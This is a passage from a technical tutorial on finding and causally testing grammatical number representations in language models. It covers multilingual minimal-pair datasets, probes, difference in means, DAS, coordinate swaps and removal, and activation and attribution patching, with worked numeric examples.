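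This method avoids awkward translations and misaligned tokens, but the two sets no longer contain the same words. The Spanish nouns might be more frequent than the English ones, or more of them might refer to people. The grammatical differences also remain. A Spanish subject relative clause has an agreeing verb whether a person translates it or a program generates it, so the Spanish pairs contain a cue that the English ones lack.

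### One frame for 34 languages

Gidi and colleagues wanted many languages and tight control, so they did not use ordinary sentences. Their prompts have the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun] [verb form]", adapted to each language. The Spanish version begins "Conjugación del verbo", and the Chinese one gives only the verb and "present tense" in brackets. They chose this wording because it gave the correct verb form the highest probability in early experiments.

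The verbs for 33 languages come from UniMorph, a collection of inflection tables, and the Chinese verbs come from a separate list. Each language has between 56 and 23,782 verbs. Gidi and colleagues tested four contrasts in both directions: "I" and "you", "I" and "he", "we" and "they", and "he" and "they". Only the last contrast changes number without changing person, so it is the only one that tests number in the sense of the running example.

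They then applied two filters separately for each model. The first keeps a verb only if its two forms are identical up to the final token. In Spanish, "meto" and "metes" (I put, you put) split into "met" + "o" and "met" + "es", so they pass. "Conozco" and "conoces" (I know, you know) split into "con" + "oz" + "co" and "con" + "oces", so they fail. For a verb that passes, the model is given the shared beginning and only has to predict the ending. The second filter removes prompts for which the model doesn't produce the right form.

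A language stayed in the analysis of a model if at least 50 prompts were left. Of the 34 languages, all but Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh met this condition for at least one model. Each remaining combination of language and model had between 96 and 2,400 prompts, and Gidi and colleagues used 50 for each contrast in their patching experiments. Coverage had more gaps for the BLOOM and Llama models than for Gemma, Mistral and Qwen.

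The frame always includes the pronoun, in the same position in both halves of a pair, even in languages where speakers normally leave it out. But each language has only one pronoun for each combination of person and number. If "he" is the only singular third-person subject and "they" the only plural one, a researcher can't hold out some subjects for testing, and can't tell an activation for plural subjects from one for the word "they". The frame also has no attractors, and the pronoun comes right before the verb, so a model can always choose the correct verb form by matching the nearest possible subject.

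Continuing these prompts also differs slightly from continuing an ordinary sentence, because a model could do it by recalling a conjugation table from a grammar book. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to agreement in natural text. Repeating the analysis with noun subjects, in the languages where this is practical, would directly test whether they do.

### How MultiBLiMP makes its pairs

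MultiBLiMP relies on UniMorph, which covers 183 languages, and on Universal Dependencies, a collection of 296 treebanks in 168 languages. A program turns these into minimal pairs in four steps.

The program first extracts sentences in which a noun is the subject of a verb, and records any auxiliary. It skips subjects that contain a conjunction, such as "the boy and the girl", because their parts may differ in number. It also skips sentences that the annotators marked as containing typos or foreign words. Jumelet and colleagues had already left out most treebanks of speech and some of historical or specialised text.

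**2. Validation.** Changing the verb's number is only useful if the result is ungrammatical, which the Turkish case shows is not guaranteed. The program therefore estimates, for each language, type of verb, number and word order,

P(verb has number x | subject has number x).

If agreement is compulsory, this should be close to 1. Here are the estimates when the subject comes first:

| | Dutch | Turkish |
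|---|---|---|
| Singular verb after singular subject | 0.988 | 0.975 |
| Plural verb after plural subject | 0.989 | 0.161 |

A statistical test then checks whether the probability is significantly above 0.9. If it is significantly below 0.9, the program discards that combination, as it does for Turkish plural subjects. If the difference isn't significant, the program labels agreement as uncertain and keeps the pairs.

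Small treebanks often end up in the uncertain group, even when every example agrees. If the true agreement rate is 0.9, the chance that all n examples agree is 0.9ⁿ, which doesn't fall below the threshold of 0.1 until n reaches 22. The correction for multiple tests raises that minimum further. A language with optional agreement and only a few examples could therefore be included by mistake.

The program looks up the verb in UniMorph and replaces it with a form that has the other number, so "The boy walks" becomes "*The boy walk". Where UniMorph has no data, the program uses forms found in the treebanks. This adds 61 languages, but only for words that occur there in both forms.

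**4. Balancing.** Most sentences in ordinary text are easy, with the subject close to the verb and no attractor. The program keeps at most 100 pairs for each condition and gives rare types of sentence a better chance of selection. The weight of a sentence is

1 / [P(x₁) × P(x₂) × …],

where each P is the share of sentences with the same value of some property, such as the subject's form or the presence of an attractor. If 10% of the sentences have an attractor, each of these gets a factor of 1/0.1 = 10, and each of the others gets 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1. The program is then nine times as likely to pick a given sentence with an attractor, other things being equal.

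These steps reduce 1.4 million pairs to 128,321, in 101 languages. The average is about 1,270 pairs per language, but Russian has 8,832 and Gujarati has seven. The pairs cover person and gender as well as number, and participles as well as finite verbs. Ninety languages have at least ten pairs for number agreement between a subject and a finite verb.

Indo-European languages are strongly over-represented, which Jumelet and colleagues say is because Universal Dependencies contains more of them and because this kind of agreement is more common in them. Because of the second reason, adding treebanks wouldn't fully solve the problem. The imbalance also affects how to interpret a count of languages. Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Catalan inherited much of their agreement from Latin, so a result that holds in all four is weaker evidence of generality than one that holds in Spanish, Finnish, Hebrew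 and Tamil. Reporting results by family shows which of the languages are related.

### Turning treebank pairs into counterfactual pairs

The two sentences in a MultiBLiMP pair have the same subject but different verb forms, as in "The boys walk" and "*The boys walks". To make a counterfactual pair, a researcher keeps the grammatical sentence up to the verb ("The boys") and writes a second opening with the subject in the other number ("The boy"). The MultiBLiMP pair often already contains the correct verb for the second opening, which here is "walks", from the ungrammatical sentence.

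This works only for some of the pairs:

- **The subject has to come before the verb.** The Faroese sample sentence "Í 2008 [var/\*vóru] ASFALT tó avlýst" (In 2008, ASFALT was nevertheless cancelled) has the verb first. A left-to-right model must predict it before seeing the subject, so no change to the subject can affect the prediction. Jumelet and colleagues score whole sentences, which handles both orders, but an experiment that predicts the verb can't use these pairs.
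- **Agreement has to be compulsory in both numbers.** Turkish singular subjects pass the validation step, but the plural opening has no single correct verb. For subjects that come before a finite verb, the test was significant for plural subjects in 58 languages, so at most 58 have clear evidence in both directions.
- **The wrong verb has to be the right one for the new subject.** In the Spanish sample "Ninguno de los dos escritores ha [colaborado/\*colaborados]" (Neither of the two writers has contributed), the participle never changes after "ha" or "han". "Colaborados" is wrong here, but it would also be wrong after a plural subject. In the Low German sample "De jungens [lachen/\*lach]" (The boys laugh), "lach" seems to be the form for "I", whereas "the boy" needs "lacht". The pipeline only needs a form that is wrong after the original subject, and both of these are.

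For the pairs that remain, a program has to inflect the noun and all the words before the verb that agree with it. Amini and colleagues' program already does this for Spanish, so its pairs are close to the counterfactual form. Extending it to other languages means writing rules for each one. A German rule, for instance, would need the noun's gender and case to choose the article. The treebank annotations help by recording which words depend on the subject, but the program also has to handle relative pronouns, embedded verbs and numerals, since "The two writers" can't become "The two writer".

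The resulting pairs also need a new check for attractors, because changing the subject's number turns an attractor into a noun that matches the subject, and vice versa. The researcher would have to select pairs again within each language to restore the four-cell balance.

### Checking a translated set

Jumelet and colleagues could only spot-check some of their 101 languages because a full manual review would have cost too much. A researcher working with two or three languages can check more thoroughly. The four checks below are ordered to save work, since a pair that fails one check doesn't need the later ones.

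Native speakers should review all four combinations of the two openings and the two verbs, in random order and without the expected answers, and judge each one separately. A pair passes if they accept exactly the two intended sentences. Asking only which verb is better would miss optional agreement, because a reviewer might prefer "değiller" after a plural subject but still accept "değil". Reviewers should also mark sentences that are grammatical but nobody would say. If 5% of the pairs are bad, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. For a set made from templates, reading the whole vocabulary is usually a better use of time than sampling pairs.

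**Syncretism.** A program can reject any pair in which the verb or the subject phrase has the same form in the singular and plural. This would remove third-person pairs in Latvian and Lithuanian, where third-person verbs have the same form for both numbers. It wouldn't catch a subject phrase that differs from its counterpart but can be read as either singular or plural. Gidi and colleagues use "Sie" as the German for "they", but at the start of a sentence "Sie" can also mean "she". "Sie spricht" (she speaks) and "Sie sprechen" (they speak) are both correct, so the plural prompt doesn't require a plural verb. Searching the inflection tables for every reading of the subject phrase would find such cases.

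**Token alignment.** The researcher should run the model's tokenizer on both openings and compare the number of tokens in each slot. French needs particular care because "le" shortens to "l'" before a vowel, so "L'auteur" and "Les auteurs" may not line up even when "Le docteur" and "Les docteurs" do. The verb forms need the same check. Jumelet and colleagues found that, across languages, models were more likely to prefer the wrong sentence when the correct verb form had more tokens than the incorrect one. If plural verbs usually take more tokens in one language and singular verbs do in another, the two sets will show opposite biases unrelated to grammar.

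The pairs should be about equally difficult for the model in each language. On MultiBLiMP, the largest Llama 3 model tested scored 97.8% in high-resource languages and 81.1% in low-resource ones, so an intervention that flips the verb less often in Basque than in English might only show that the model is worse at Basque. Before intervening, a researcher should compare the two languages on accuracy in each of the four cells and on the average effect of the subject's number on the verb preference. If they differ, the researcher should first adjust attractors, the number of tokens in the verb forms, and how predictable the sentences are, since all three affected scores in MultiBLiMP. Surprisingly, the distance between subject and verb did not lower scores. If a gap remains, the researcher can compare subsets of pairs on which the subject has a similar effect in both languages, and also report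 results for the full sets.

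## Extracting a number direction and testing that the model uses it

Once the pairs are balanced and checked, a researcher can use them to look for grammatical number in the model's activations. Most studies assume that number varies along a direction. If a is a vector of length 1 in that direction and f(x) is the activation on opening x, the activation's coordinate for number is the dot product f(x)·a, the sum of the products of matching entries. Researchers have to find a and then test whether changing this coordinate changes the verb the model predicts.

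### Probe, difference in means and DAS

A linear probe estimates the probability that the subject is plural:

p(plural | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·f(x) + c))).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant c until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Dividing w by its length gives the direction.

The difference in means needs no training:

w = (average of f(x) over plural openings) − (average of f(x) over singular openings).

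Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a random direction. It replaces the base's coordinate along that direction with the source's, lets the model finish its computation, and adjusts the direction to make the source's verb more probable. The model's weights stay fixed. In symbols, DAS looks for the a that minimises

−Σ ln p(source's verb | base opening, after the swap along a),

where the sum runs over the training pairs.

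| Method | What it uses | What it can mistake for number |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations and their singular or plural labels | Anything that predicts the label, even if the model ignores it |
| Difference in means | Activations and their labels | Anything whose average differs between the two sides |
| DAS | Both openings of a pair, the source's verb, and every layer after the swap | Anything that pushes the output towards that verb |

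Training the probe and computing the difference in means don't require knowing which openings are paired, but pairing still helps because it keeps properties such as animacy equally common among the singular and plural openings.

Even on balanced data, the difference in means and a probe can give different directions. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (n + t, t), where n is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and t is an unrelated feature that varies widely, such as topic. The average of t is the same for singular and plural, so the difference in means is (2, 0). A probe can do better by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which cancels t and leaves n. Its direction is (1, −1), scaled to unit length.

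The probe's direction is better for reading number but may be worse for changing it. A singular opening has activation (−1 + t, t), and its plural partner has (1 + t, t). Swapping along the difference in means turns the singular activation into exactly the plural one. Swapping along the probe's direction instead produces (t, t − 1). This moves the first coordinate only halfway and also changes the second, which number never affects. If later layers read only the first coordinate, the probe's swap has half the intended effect.

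Arora and colleagues found that a probe's direction changed the model's output more when the probe's training penalised large weights. On Pythia-70M, the effect was 1.72 with no penalty, 2.70 with the best penalty and 2.57 with one ten times stronger than the best. They leave the reason open. It may be partly mathematical, because with equal numbers of singular and plural examples, a very heavy penalty turns the probe's direction towards the difference in means.

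DAS has a different weakness. If every training pair uses "is" and "are" as the answers, DAS may find a direction that promotes the word "are" rather than one that represents a plural subject. Testing the same direction on other verbs, without retraining it, would show whether this had happened.

### Swapping one coordinate

All three methods yield a direction, so the same intervention can test them. It replaces the base activation with

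f(b) + (f(s)·a − f(b)·a) a.

Let a = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Let the base activation be f(b) = (1, 0) and the source activation f(s) = (2, 3). The swap then takes three steps:

- The base's coordinate is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the source's is 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6.
- The difference is 3.0, and 3.0 times a is (1.8, 2.4).
- Adding this to the base gives (2.8, 2.4).

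The swap changed only the activation's coordinate along a. That coordinate now matches the source's, since 2.8 × 0.6 + 2.4 × 0.8 = 3.6. The coordinate along (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to a, is still −0.8, as in the base.

The vector a must have length 1. With (3, 4), which points the same way but has length 5, the formula would add (45, 60), which is 25 times the correct amount. The sign of a doesn't matter, because reversing the vector reverses both the difference and the direction in which the formula adds it, so a researcher doesn't need to know which end of the direction is plural.

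### The log odds-ratio

To score a swap, Arora and colleagues compare the model's preference between the two verbs before and after it. If the base's verb is "is" and the source's is "are", the log odds-ratio is

ln [ p(is)/p(are) before × p(are)/p(is) after ].

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.30 and "are" 0.02 before the swap, and 0.05 and 0.20 after it. "Is" was 15 times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" is 4 times as likely as "is" after it, so the score is ln(15 × 4) = ln 60, or about 4.1. This is how far the logit difference moved, from 2.7 in favour of "is" to 1.4 in favour of "are".

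A score of zero means that the swap had no effect, and a negative score means that it moved the preference the wrong way. A positive score doesn't guarantee that the model now prefers the other verb. If the probabilities after the swap were 0.20 for "is" and 0.05 for "are", the score would be ln 3.75, or 1.3, but the model would still prefer "is". The preference flips in this example only if the score exceeds 2.7, so a study should also report how often the swap flips the preference.

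### The comparison on Pythia

Arora and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing a direction on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In each layer, they made the swap in the residual stream at the last token of every span and kept the position with the largest average effect. They averaged these maxima over the layers. The table gives the results for three models, averaged over all 29 CausalGym tasks. The last three columns show the results minus the score on a control task.

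| Model | DAS | Probe | Means | DAS, minus control | Probe, minus control | Means, minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

Before the subtraction, DAS had about three times the effect of the other methods. After it, the probe scored highest on both of the larger models. A random direction scored 0.03 on the 1B model, so all three methods did better than chance. Linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference in means for how coordinates vary together, scored only 0.29.

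The control task keeps the same sentences and the same two groups, but the swap has to make the model predict "dog" or "give" instead of "is" or "are". No rule of English links the number of "author" to the choice between "dog" and "give", so success on the control should come from the method's flexibility. Arora and colleagues call the score on the real task minus the score on the control "selectivity".

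The idea is adapted from Hewitt and Liang, who proposed control tasks for probes in 2019. A control task gives each word an arbitrary label. A probe flexible enough to memorise those labels may also have memorised which nouns are plural, so Hewitt and Liang suggested comparing its accuracy on the control task with its accuracy on the real one. In the earlier example, with 40 noun forms in a space of 512 dimensions, a probe could memorise the labels in this way.

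### How training can create an effect

DAS is the only one of these methods that trains on the model's output. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, c and e. c is −1 after singular subjects and +1 after plural ones, but the later layers don't use it. The later layers add 4e to the log odds of "are" over "is", but e is always 0 on real sentences.

This part of the activation plays no role in agreement, so copying all of it from a plural run into a singular one changes c but not the verb. But DAS can choose the direction a = (0.6, 0.8). The singular activation (−1, 0) has the coordinate −0.6 along a, and the plural activation (1, 0) has 0.6. Swapping in the plural coordinate adds 1.2a to the singular activation and gives (−0.28, 0.96), so e rises from 0 to 0.96 and the log odds of "are" rise by 3.8. The swap changes e based on the number information in c, although the model itself never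 connects the two. Such directions are easier to find when there are hundreds or thousands of dimensions to search.

There is good evidence that DAS does this in practice. According to Arora and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found in 2023 that a variant of DAS had substantial effects on a randomly initialised model, which can't contain a mechanism for any task. Arora and colleagues also found effects before training began when they used DAS to study how Pythia-1B learns two other constructions.

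Another check is to compare the swap with copying the whole activation, as CausalGym does. On the 1B model, copying the whole activation scored 4.23 on average, while DAS scored 10.74. In one task, the comma in "While the students dressed, the comedian who told bad jokes" determines whether "was" or "for" should come next. Copying the whole activation scored 3.20 on that task, and DAS scored 22.09. The whole activation contains everything that the source sentence changed at that position. Swapping a single coordinate can therefore have a larger effect only if the rest of the activation would have counteracted it, or if the swap affects the model in a way the source sentence doesn't.

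A high control score shows that DAS can create an effect, but not that it did so on the real task. Subtracting the control score also affects the methods differently, because DAS learns a new direction for "dog" and "give", while the probe and the difference in means depend only on the two groups of sentences and keep the same direction. Selectivity is therefore a reasonable warning about DAS but a poor basis for ranking the three methods.

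### The three agreement tasks

The averages cover word order, pronouns, negation and punctuation as well as agreement. The per-task results for Pythia-1B show a different pattern for number. The first figure in each cell is the log odds-ratio, and the second is that figure minus the control.

| Agreement across | DAS | Probe | Difference in means | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a prepositional phrase | 5.81 / 4.74 | 4.78 / 6.26 | 3.86 / 5.00 | 4.91 / 6.27 |
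| a subject relative clause | 6.62 / 4.13 | 5.23 / 6.97 | 4.24 / 5.60 | 5.51 / 7.32 |
| an object relative clause | 5.30 / 3.94 | 4.75 / 6.55 | 3.72 / 5.10 | 4.44 / 6.01 |

On these tasks DAS has only 1.1 to 1.3 times the effect of the probe, compared with 2.9 times over all tasks. The probe's direction has 95% to 107% of the effect of copying the whole activation, and the difference in means has 77% to 84%. A single direction in this model's 2,048-dimensional residual stream therefore accounts for most of the source sentence's effect on the verb. This is strong evidence that Pythia-1B uses a nearly linear representation of number, at least for "is" and "are" at the position in each layer where the effect is greatest.

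The singular and plural labels matter, since principal component analysis, which takes the direction of greatest variation without using them, scored below 0.4 on all three tasks. The second noun, the preposition and the noun's meaning also vary across these sentences, and together they seem to account for more of the variation than number does.

Subtracting the control scores raises the probe's scores, so some of the control scores must be negative. The choice of control words probably explains this. "Give" is a plural verb form, so a swap from singular to plural should make it more probable. If the control made "give" the answer for singular subjects, the swap would move the preference the wrong way. The probe is unlikely to be the cause, because scores rise by a similar amount when the whole activation is copied, which involves no learned direction. For agreement, two words unrelated to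 number, such as "often" and "never", would make a better control.

### Removing number

The swap tests whether changing one coordinate is enough to change the verb. Removal tests whether the model can still choose the verb without the information. For one direction, the formula is

f′ = f − (f·a) a.

With a = (0.6, 0.8) and f = (1, 0), this gives (0.64, −0.48), whose coordinate along a is zero.

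Lasri and colleagues applied this method to BERT in 2022, using the Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues. They trained new probes and repeated the removal until no probe could detect number. Depending on the layer, they had to remove 17 to 70 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representations of nouns, and 1 to 44 at the verb's position, where a mask token replaced the verb.

The table shows how many percentage points of agreement accuracy BERT lost when they removed number at either position.

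| Layer | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed at the subject | 32 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removed at the masked verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Up to about layer 6, BERT needs the number information at the subject. From layer 10, it needs the information at the verb, and removing number information from the subject does no harm. A probe would not have revealed this change, because it can read a noun's number from every layer.

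Removing dozens of directions could damage the model in other ways, so Lasri and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions. Performance fell by at most 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point at any other layer. This control is lenient because a random direction usually contains little of the variation between activations. Their next experiment provides a stricter control by removing directions that do carry information about number, but in the wrong place.

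### Whether nouns and verbs share a direction

Lasri and colleagues removed the verb's number directions at the subject and the noun's number directions at the masked verb. Neither removal lowered BERT's accuracy on agreement. They then trained probes on nouns and verbs together. Removing the directions these probes found lowered accuracy when done at the subject but had little effect at the masked verb. BERT therefore uses different number directions for nouns and verbs.

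The probes' weights also differed between nouns and verbs. In the first six layers, the noun and verb directions were roughly opposite, and in later layers they were mostly at right angles. In a low layer, a probe trained on verbs systematically gave the wrong answer for nouns. Lasri and colleagues suggest that ambiguous words such as "hit", which can be a singular noun or a plural verb, may be responsible. The "-s" ending could have the same effect, because it marks plural nouns but singular verbs.

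In the other main study of BERT, *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) reached the same conclusion. They used the same repeated probing to find up to eight directions, but reversed the coordinates along them instead of deleting them. Reversal should make BERT choose the wrong verb, whereas deletion should leave accuracy near 50%. All their sentences have a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy".

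Hao and Linzen lowered BERT's accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4% by reversing number at every position in layer 8. In layers 10 to 12, reversing number along directions found at the subject's position had no effect. When they used directions found at the masked verb, reversing number in layer 12 lowered accuracy to 7.6%. They repeated the main experiment on 25 other BERT models with different random starting weights and got similar results.

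The effect also depended on where they intervened. Reversing number at the subject alone in layer 8 left accuracy at 57.5%. In "The author that admires the teachers", the embedded verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. In such sentences, reversing number at the subject had no effect, whether or not it was also reversed at the embedded verb, so BERT must have spread the information to further positions. When only the subject showed number, reversing it there in any of layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. This is another reason to use past-tense verbs in relative clauses, because a second cue can make it look as if the model doesn't use a real number direction at the subject.

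These layer numbers don't carry over to current left-to-right models, but a researcher should still extract a separate direction at each layer and position. They shouldn't expect a direction from "authors" to work at "senators".

### How far each method moves an activation

Studies that claim to change number can change the coordinate in quite different ways. Suppose singular subjects have the value 3 along some direction, plural subjects have the value 5, and the base is singular.

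| Intervention | New value of the coordinate | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | The source's value | 5 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 |
| Removal around the average | The average over both groups | 4 |
| Reversal with strength α | (1 − α) times the old value | −12 with α = 5 |
| AlterRep with strength α | α times the old value's size, with the chosen sign | 12 or −12 with α = 4 |

Setting the value to 0 is meant to erase number, but in this example 0 lies beyond the singular value, so the model might treat every subject as singular. Accuracy on balanced data would fall to 50%, just as if the information had gone. Subtracting the average first avoids this. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that determines which language a model writes in, uses this version:

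f′ = f − ((f − μ)·a) a,

where μ is the average activation.

Reversal also assumes that singular and plural lie on opposite sides of zero. Hao and Linzen tried strengths of 2, 3 and 5, and report results for 5 because it had the greatest effect. At 5, each coordinate moves to the other side of zero and ends up four times as far from zero as it started, probably well beyond anything BERT computes on real sentences. They report qualitatively similar results at weaker settings. The experiment is good evidence that these directions control the verb, but 84.6% overstates the effect of an ordinary change of number.

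AlterRep pushes activations across the boundary a probe has learned. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to study whether BERT represents a word as being inside a relative clause, and used agreement only to measure the result. In "The skater the officers love [blank] happy", the missing verb is outside the clause and should agree with "skater". If the intervention makes BERT represent the verb as inside the clause, BERT should make it agree with "officers" instead. The probes were trained only on past-tense sentences so that they couldn't pick up agreement by accident.

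Every layer of BERT contained information about the clause's boundaries, but only changes to that information in the middle layers affected the verb as grammar predicts. According to Hao and Linzen, the largest effect in that study was no more than 35 percentage points.

### Side effects and newer models

To check that their intervention had not just disrupted BERT, Hao and Linzen reversed the number coordinates of words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. Reversing coordinates along eight random directions instead raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 52.8. A fair control should also move the activation as far as the real intervention does. *Steering the Language Axis* does this by scaling each random vector to the length of the real intervention.

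*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which changes tense and aspect while a model writes whole sentences, notes that few studies systematically measure the side effects of an intervention or how strong it should be.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) applies the test to longer text and larger models, including Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. At each word, the procedure first checks whether "is", "are", "was" and "were" have enough combined probability for agreement to matter. If they do, it reflects the activation at the last token across the number axis, just strongly enough to reverse the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. This produces text with the wrong verb forms while disturbing other words as little as possible. Because the procedure chooses a strength that flips the verb, the flip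 is weak evidence that the model uses this direction. Better evidence would be that a small change is enough and that a random direction needs a much larger one.

Similar edits can test properties that vary by degree instead of having two values. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou (2026) edits the model's vectors to change how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and finds that this shifts which structures the model produces. The same vectors also contain a signal about prediction errors that the model does not use when producing sentences.

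Solinsky and Pakhomov question whether singular and plural are two ends of one scale. Removing plural features from a plural subject in Pythia-70M made the model choose singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it choose plural verbs. Features for singular nouns and singular verbs worked less well. They conclude that the model marks plural and represents singular as the absence of that mark, and they report similar results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

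A direction alone can't show which account is right, because the difference in means is 2 whether singular and plural are −1 and +1 or 0 and 2. Setting the coordinate to 0 distinguishes the two accounts. On the first, the model loses the number information and should make errors with both kinds of subject. On the second, every subject becomes singular, so errors should occur only after plural subjects. Researchers running removal experiments should therefore report accuracy separately for singular and plural subjects.

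## Tracing which parts of the model carry number

A direction describes how a model represents number at one layer and position, but not how the information got there from the subject. Activation patching traces the route. The researcher copies one whole activation from the source run into the base run, records the model's verb preference, and repeats this for every layer and position.

### Normalised recovery

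Let the base be "The author near the senators", the source "The authors near the senators", and the contrast the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose the contrast is −2 in the base run, +3 in the source run and +1 after patching. Normalised recovery is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − base) / (source − base) = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 0.6.

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the model prefers the source's verb as strongly as it does on the source sentence. In this example, any recovery above 0.4 makes the contrast positive and flips the model's preferred verb. The 83% and 42% that Yao and colleagues report for their circuit are recoveries of this kind.

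Recovery makes easy and hard pairs comparable, but it becomes unstable when the model barely distinguishes the two openings. If the contrast is 0.4 in the base run and 0.6 in the source run, a patch that raises it to 1.0 has a recovery of 3. A few such pairs can dominate the average recovery, so averaging the contrasts over all pairs first and dividing once is safer.

### Following number from the subject to the verb

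Some recoveries are known in advance. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the subject, so copying that vector turns one sentence into the other and gives exactly 1, while copying any other position gives 0. After the last layer, only the last position matters, and it gives 1. The layers in between are informative. These invented values show a typical pattern for a 12-layer model:

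| After layer | author(s) | near | the | senators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the first layer) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

This model moves most of the number information between layers 4 and 8. To find out what moves it, the researcher patches the output of each attention head and each MLP in those layers at "senators". A head with high recovery probably brings the information from the subject, and an MLP with high recovery probably processes it after it arrives. Low recovery is harder to interpret, because the model may keep a second copy of the information somewhere else.

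In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found such a route in Pythia-1B, though not for agreement. They studied sentences in which an early word such as "who" determines what can follow the verb. The sentence can end after "The man knows who the teacher liked", but it needs an object such as "her" after "The man knows that the teacher liked". A few heads in the middle layers carried the information from the early word to the last one, and the same heads did this in different constructions. The pattern was different for sentences that required the model to recall a country from its capital, so distance alone doesn't explain the result.

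Kumon and Yanaka found no common route for "any" and "ever", which need a context such as a negation or a question. A route found in one construction may therefore not exist in another, even if linguists treat the two as the same phenomenon. They also compared patching with DAS on sentences with entirely new vocabulary. The DAS results fluctuated, while the patching results stayed much the same, which is an advantage of using a method that requires no training.

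### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component it tests, which becomes expensive with thousands of components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (source activation − base activation) · gradient of the contrast.

For very small changes to an activation, the gradient computed on the base run gives the change in the contrast per unit of change in each entry. The formula requires only one run on each sentence and one backward pass.

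The estimate assumes that the contrast keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the base value to the source value. Suppose a component has the value x = 0 after a singular subject and x = 1 after a plural one, and that

contrast = −2 + 10 · max(0, x − 0.5).

The contrast is −2 at x = 0 and +3 at x = 1, so patching this component has a recovery of 1. But the contrast doesn't change until x passes 0.5, so the gradient at x = 0 is 0 and attribution patching estimates no effect. In the opposite direction, the gradient at x = 1 is 10, so attribution patching estimates a change of −10, but the real change is −5.

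Solinsky and Pakhomov encountered this problem when they used gradients to choose 60 candidate interventions on Pythia-70M's sparse autoencoder features, looking for ones that would change the verb between singular and plural. On sentences where a phrase or clause follows the subject, the search found three plural-noun features in the first MLP layer. On sentences where the subject is inside a relative clause, it found only one of the three, although patching showed that the other two also made the verb plural there.

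The method did worse on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, where it missed important features in the embedding layer. Solinsky and Pakhomov think the gradients had shrunk by the time they reached the early layers. They therefore patched all 16,384 embedding features for Gemma and all 32,768 for Llama, and found number features that the gradients had missed. The same exhaustive search on Pythia-70M's embedding layer found nothing new. Gradients are a reasonable way to shortlist components, but a researcher should confirm each effect by patching, and also patch a random sample of the rejected components to estimate how many important ones the gradients missed.

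### Individual neurons

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* applied a form of activation patching to single neurons in 2021. It tested five sizes of GPT-2, as well as Transformer-XL and XLNet, on 300 sentence openings for each of six constructions. In two constructions, the verb directly followed its subject, and in one of these both were inside a relative clause. In the other four, one adverb, two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separated the subject from the verb.

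The paper changed the subject's number, stored the value of one neuron, and put that value into the run on the original opening. It then measured the relative change in the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities:

effect = (ratio after / ratio before) − 1,

where the ratio is the probability of the originally incorrect verb divided by that of the correct one. A neuron that doubles this ratio scores 1.

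Changing the subject itself, instead of one neuron, gave average effects between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb came right after its subject. This effect is e^(2d) − 1 for a single pair, in the notation used earlier for scoring verbs, so the model's general lean towards one verb form cancels out. But averaging these values gives easy pairs far too much influence. Effects of 10 and 10,000 average 5,005, so the first pair hardly counts, which averaging log ratios avoids.

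GPT-2 and Transformer-XL appeared to use two mechanisms, one of which was active only when the subject and verb were adjacent. XLNet, which learns from sentences in many different word orders, used one mechanism for all the constructions. The more similar two constructions were, the more their most important neurons overlapped. The mechanisms in larger models resembled those in smaller ones but involved more layers.

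Testing neurons one at a time can miss groups of neurons that matter only in combination, and the paper leaves testing such groups to future work. It also found no consistent pattern in the attention heads, so it could not show how information about number reached the verb. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) extended the approach to multilingual models in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*.

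### Whether kinds of agreement share units

"The author is", "these authors" and "the authors admire themselves" all involve agreement, but between different words. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) asked in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* whether models use the same units for all three. They tested seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on BLiMP's 67 sets of grammaticality pairs. Each unit is one entry of the residual stream at one layer, so GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers of 1,600 entries, has 76,800 units.

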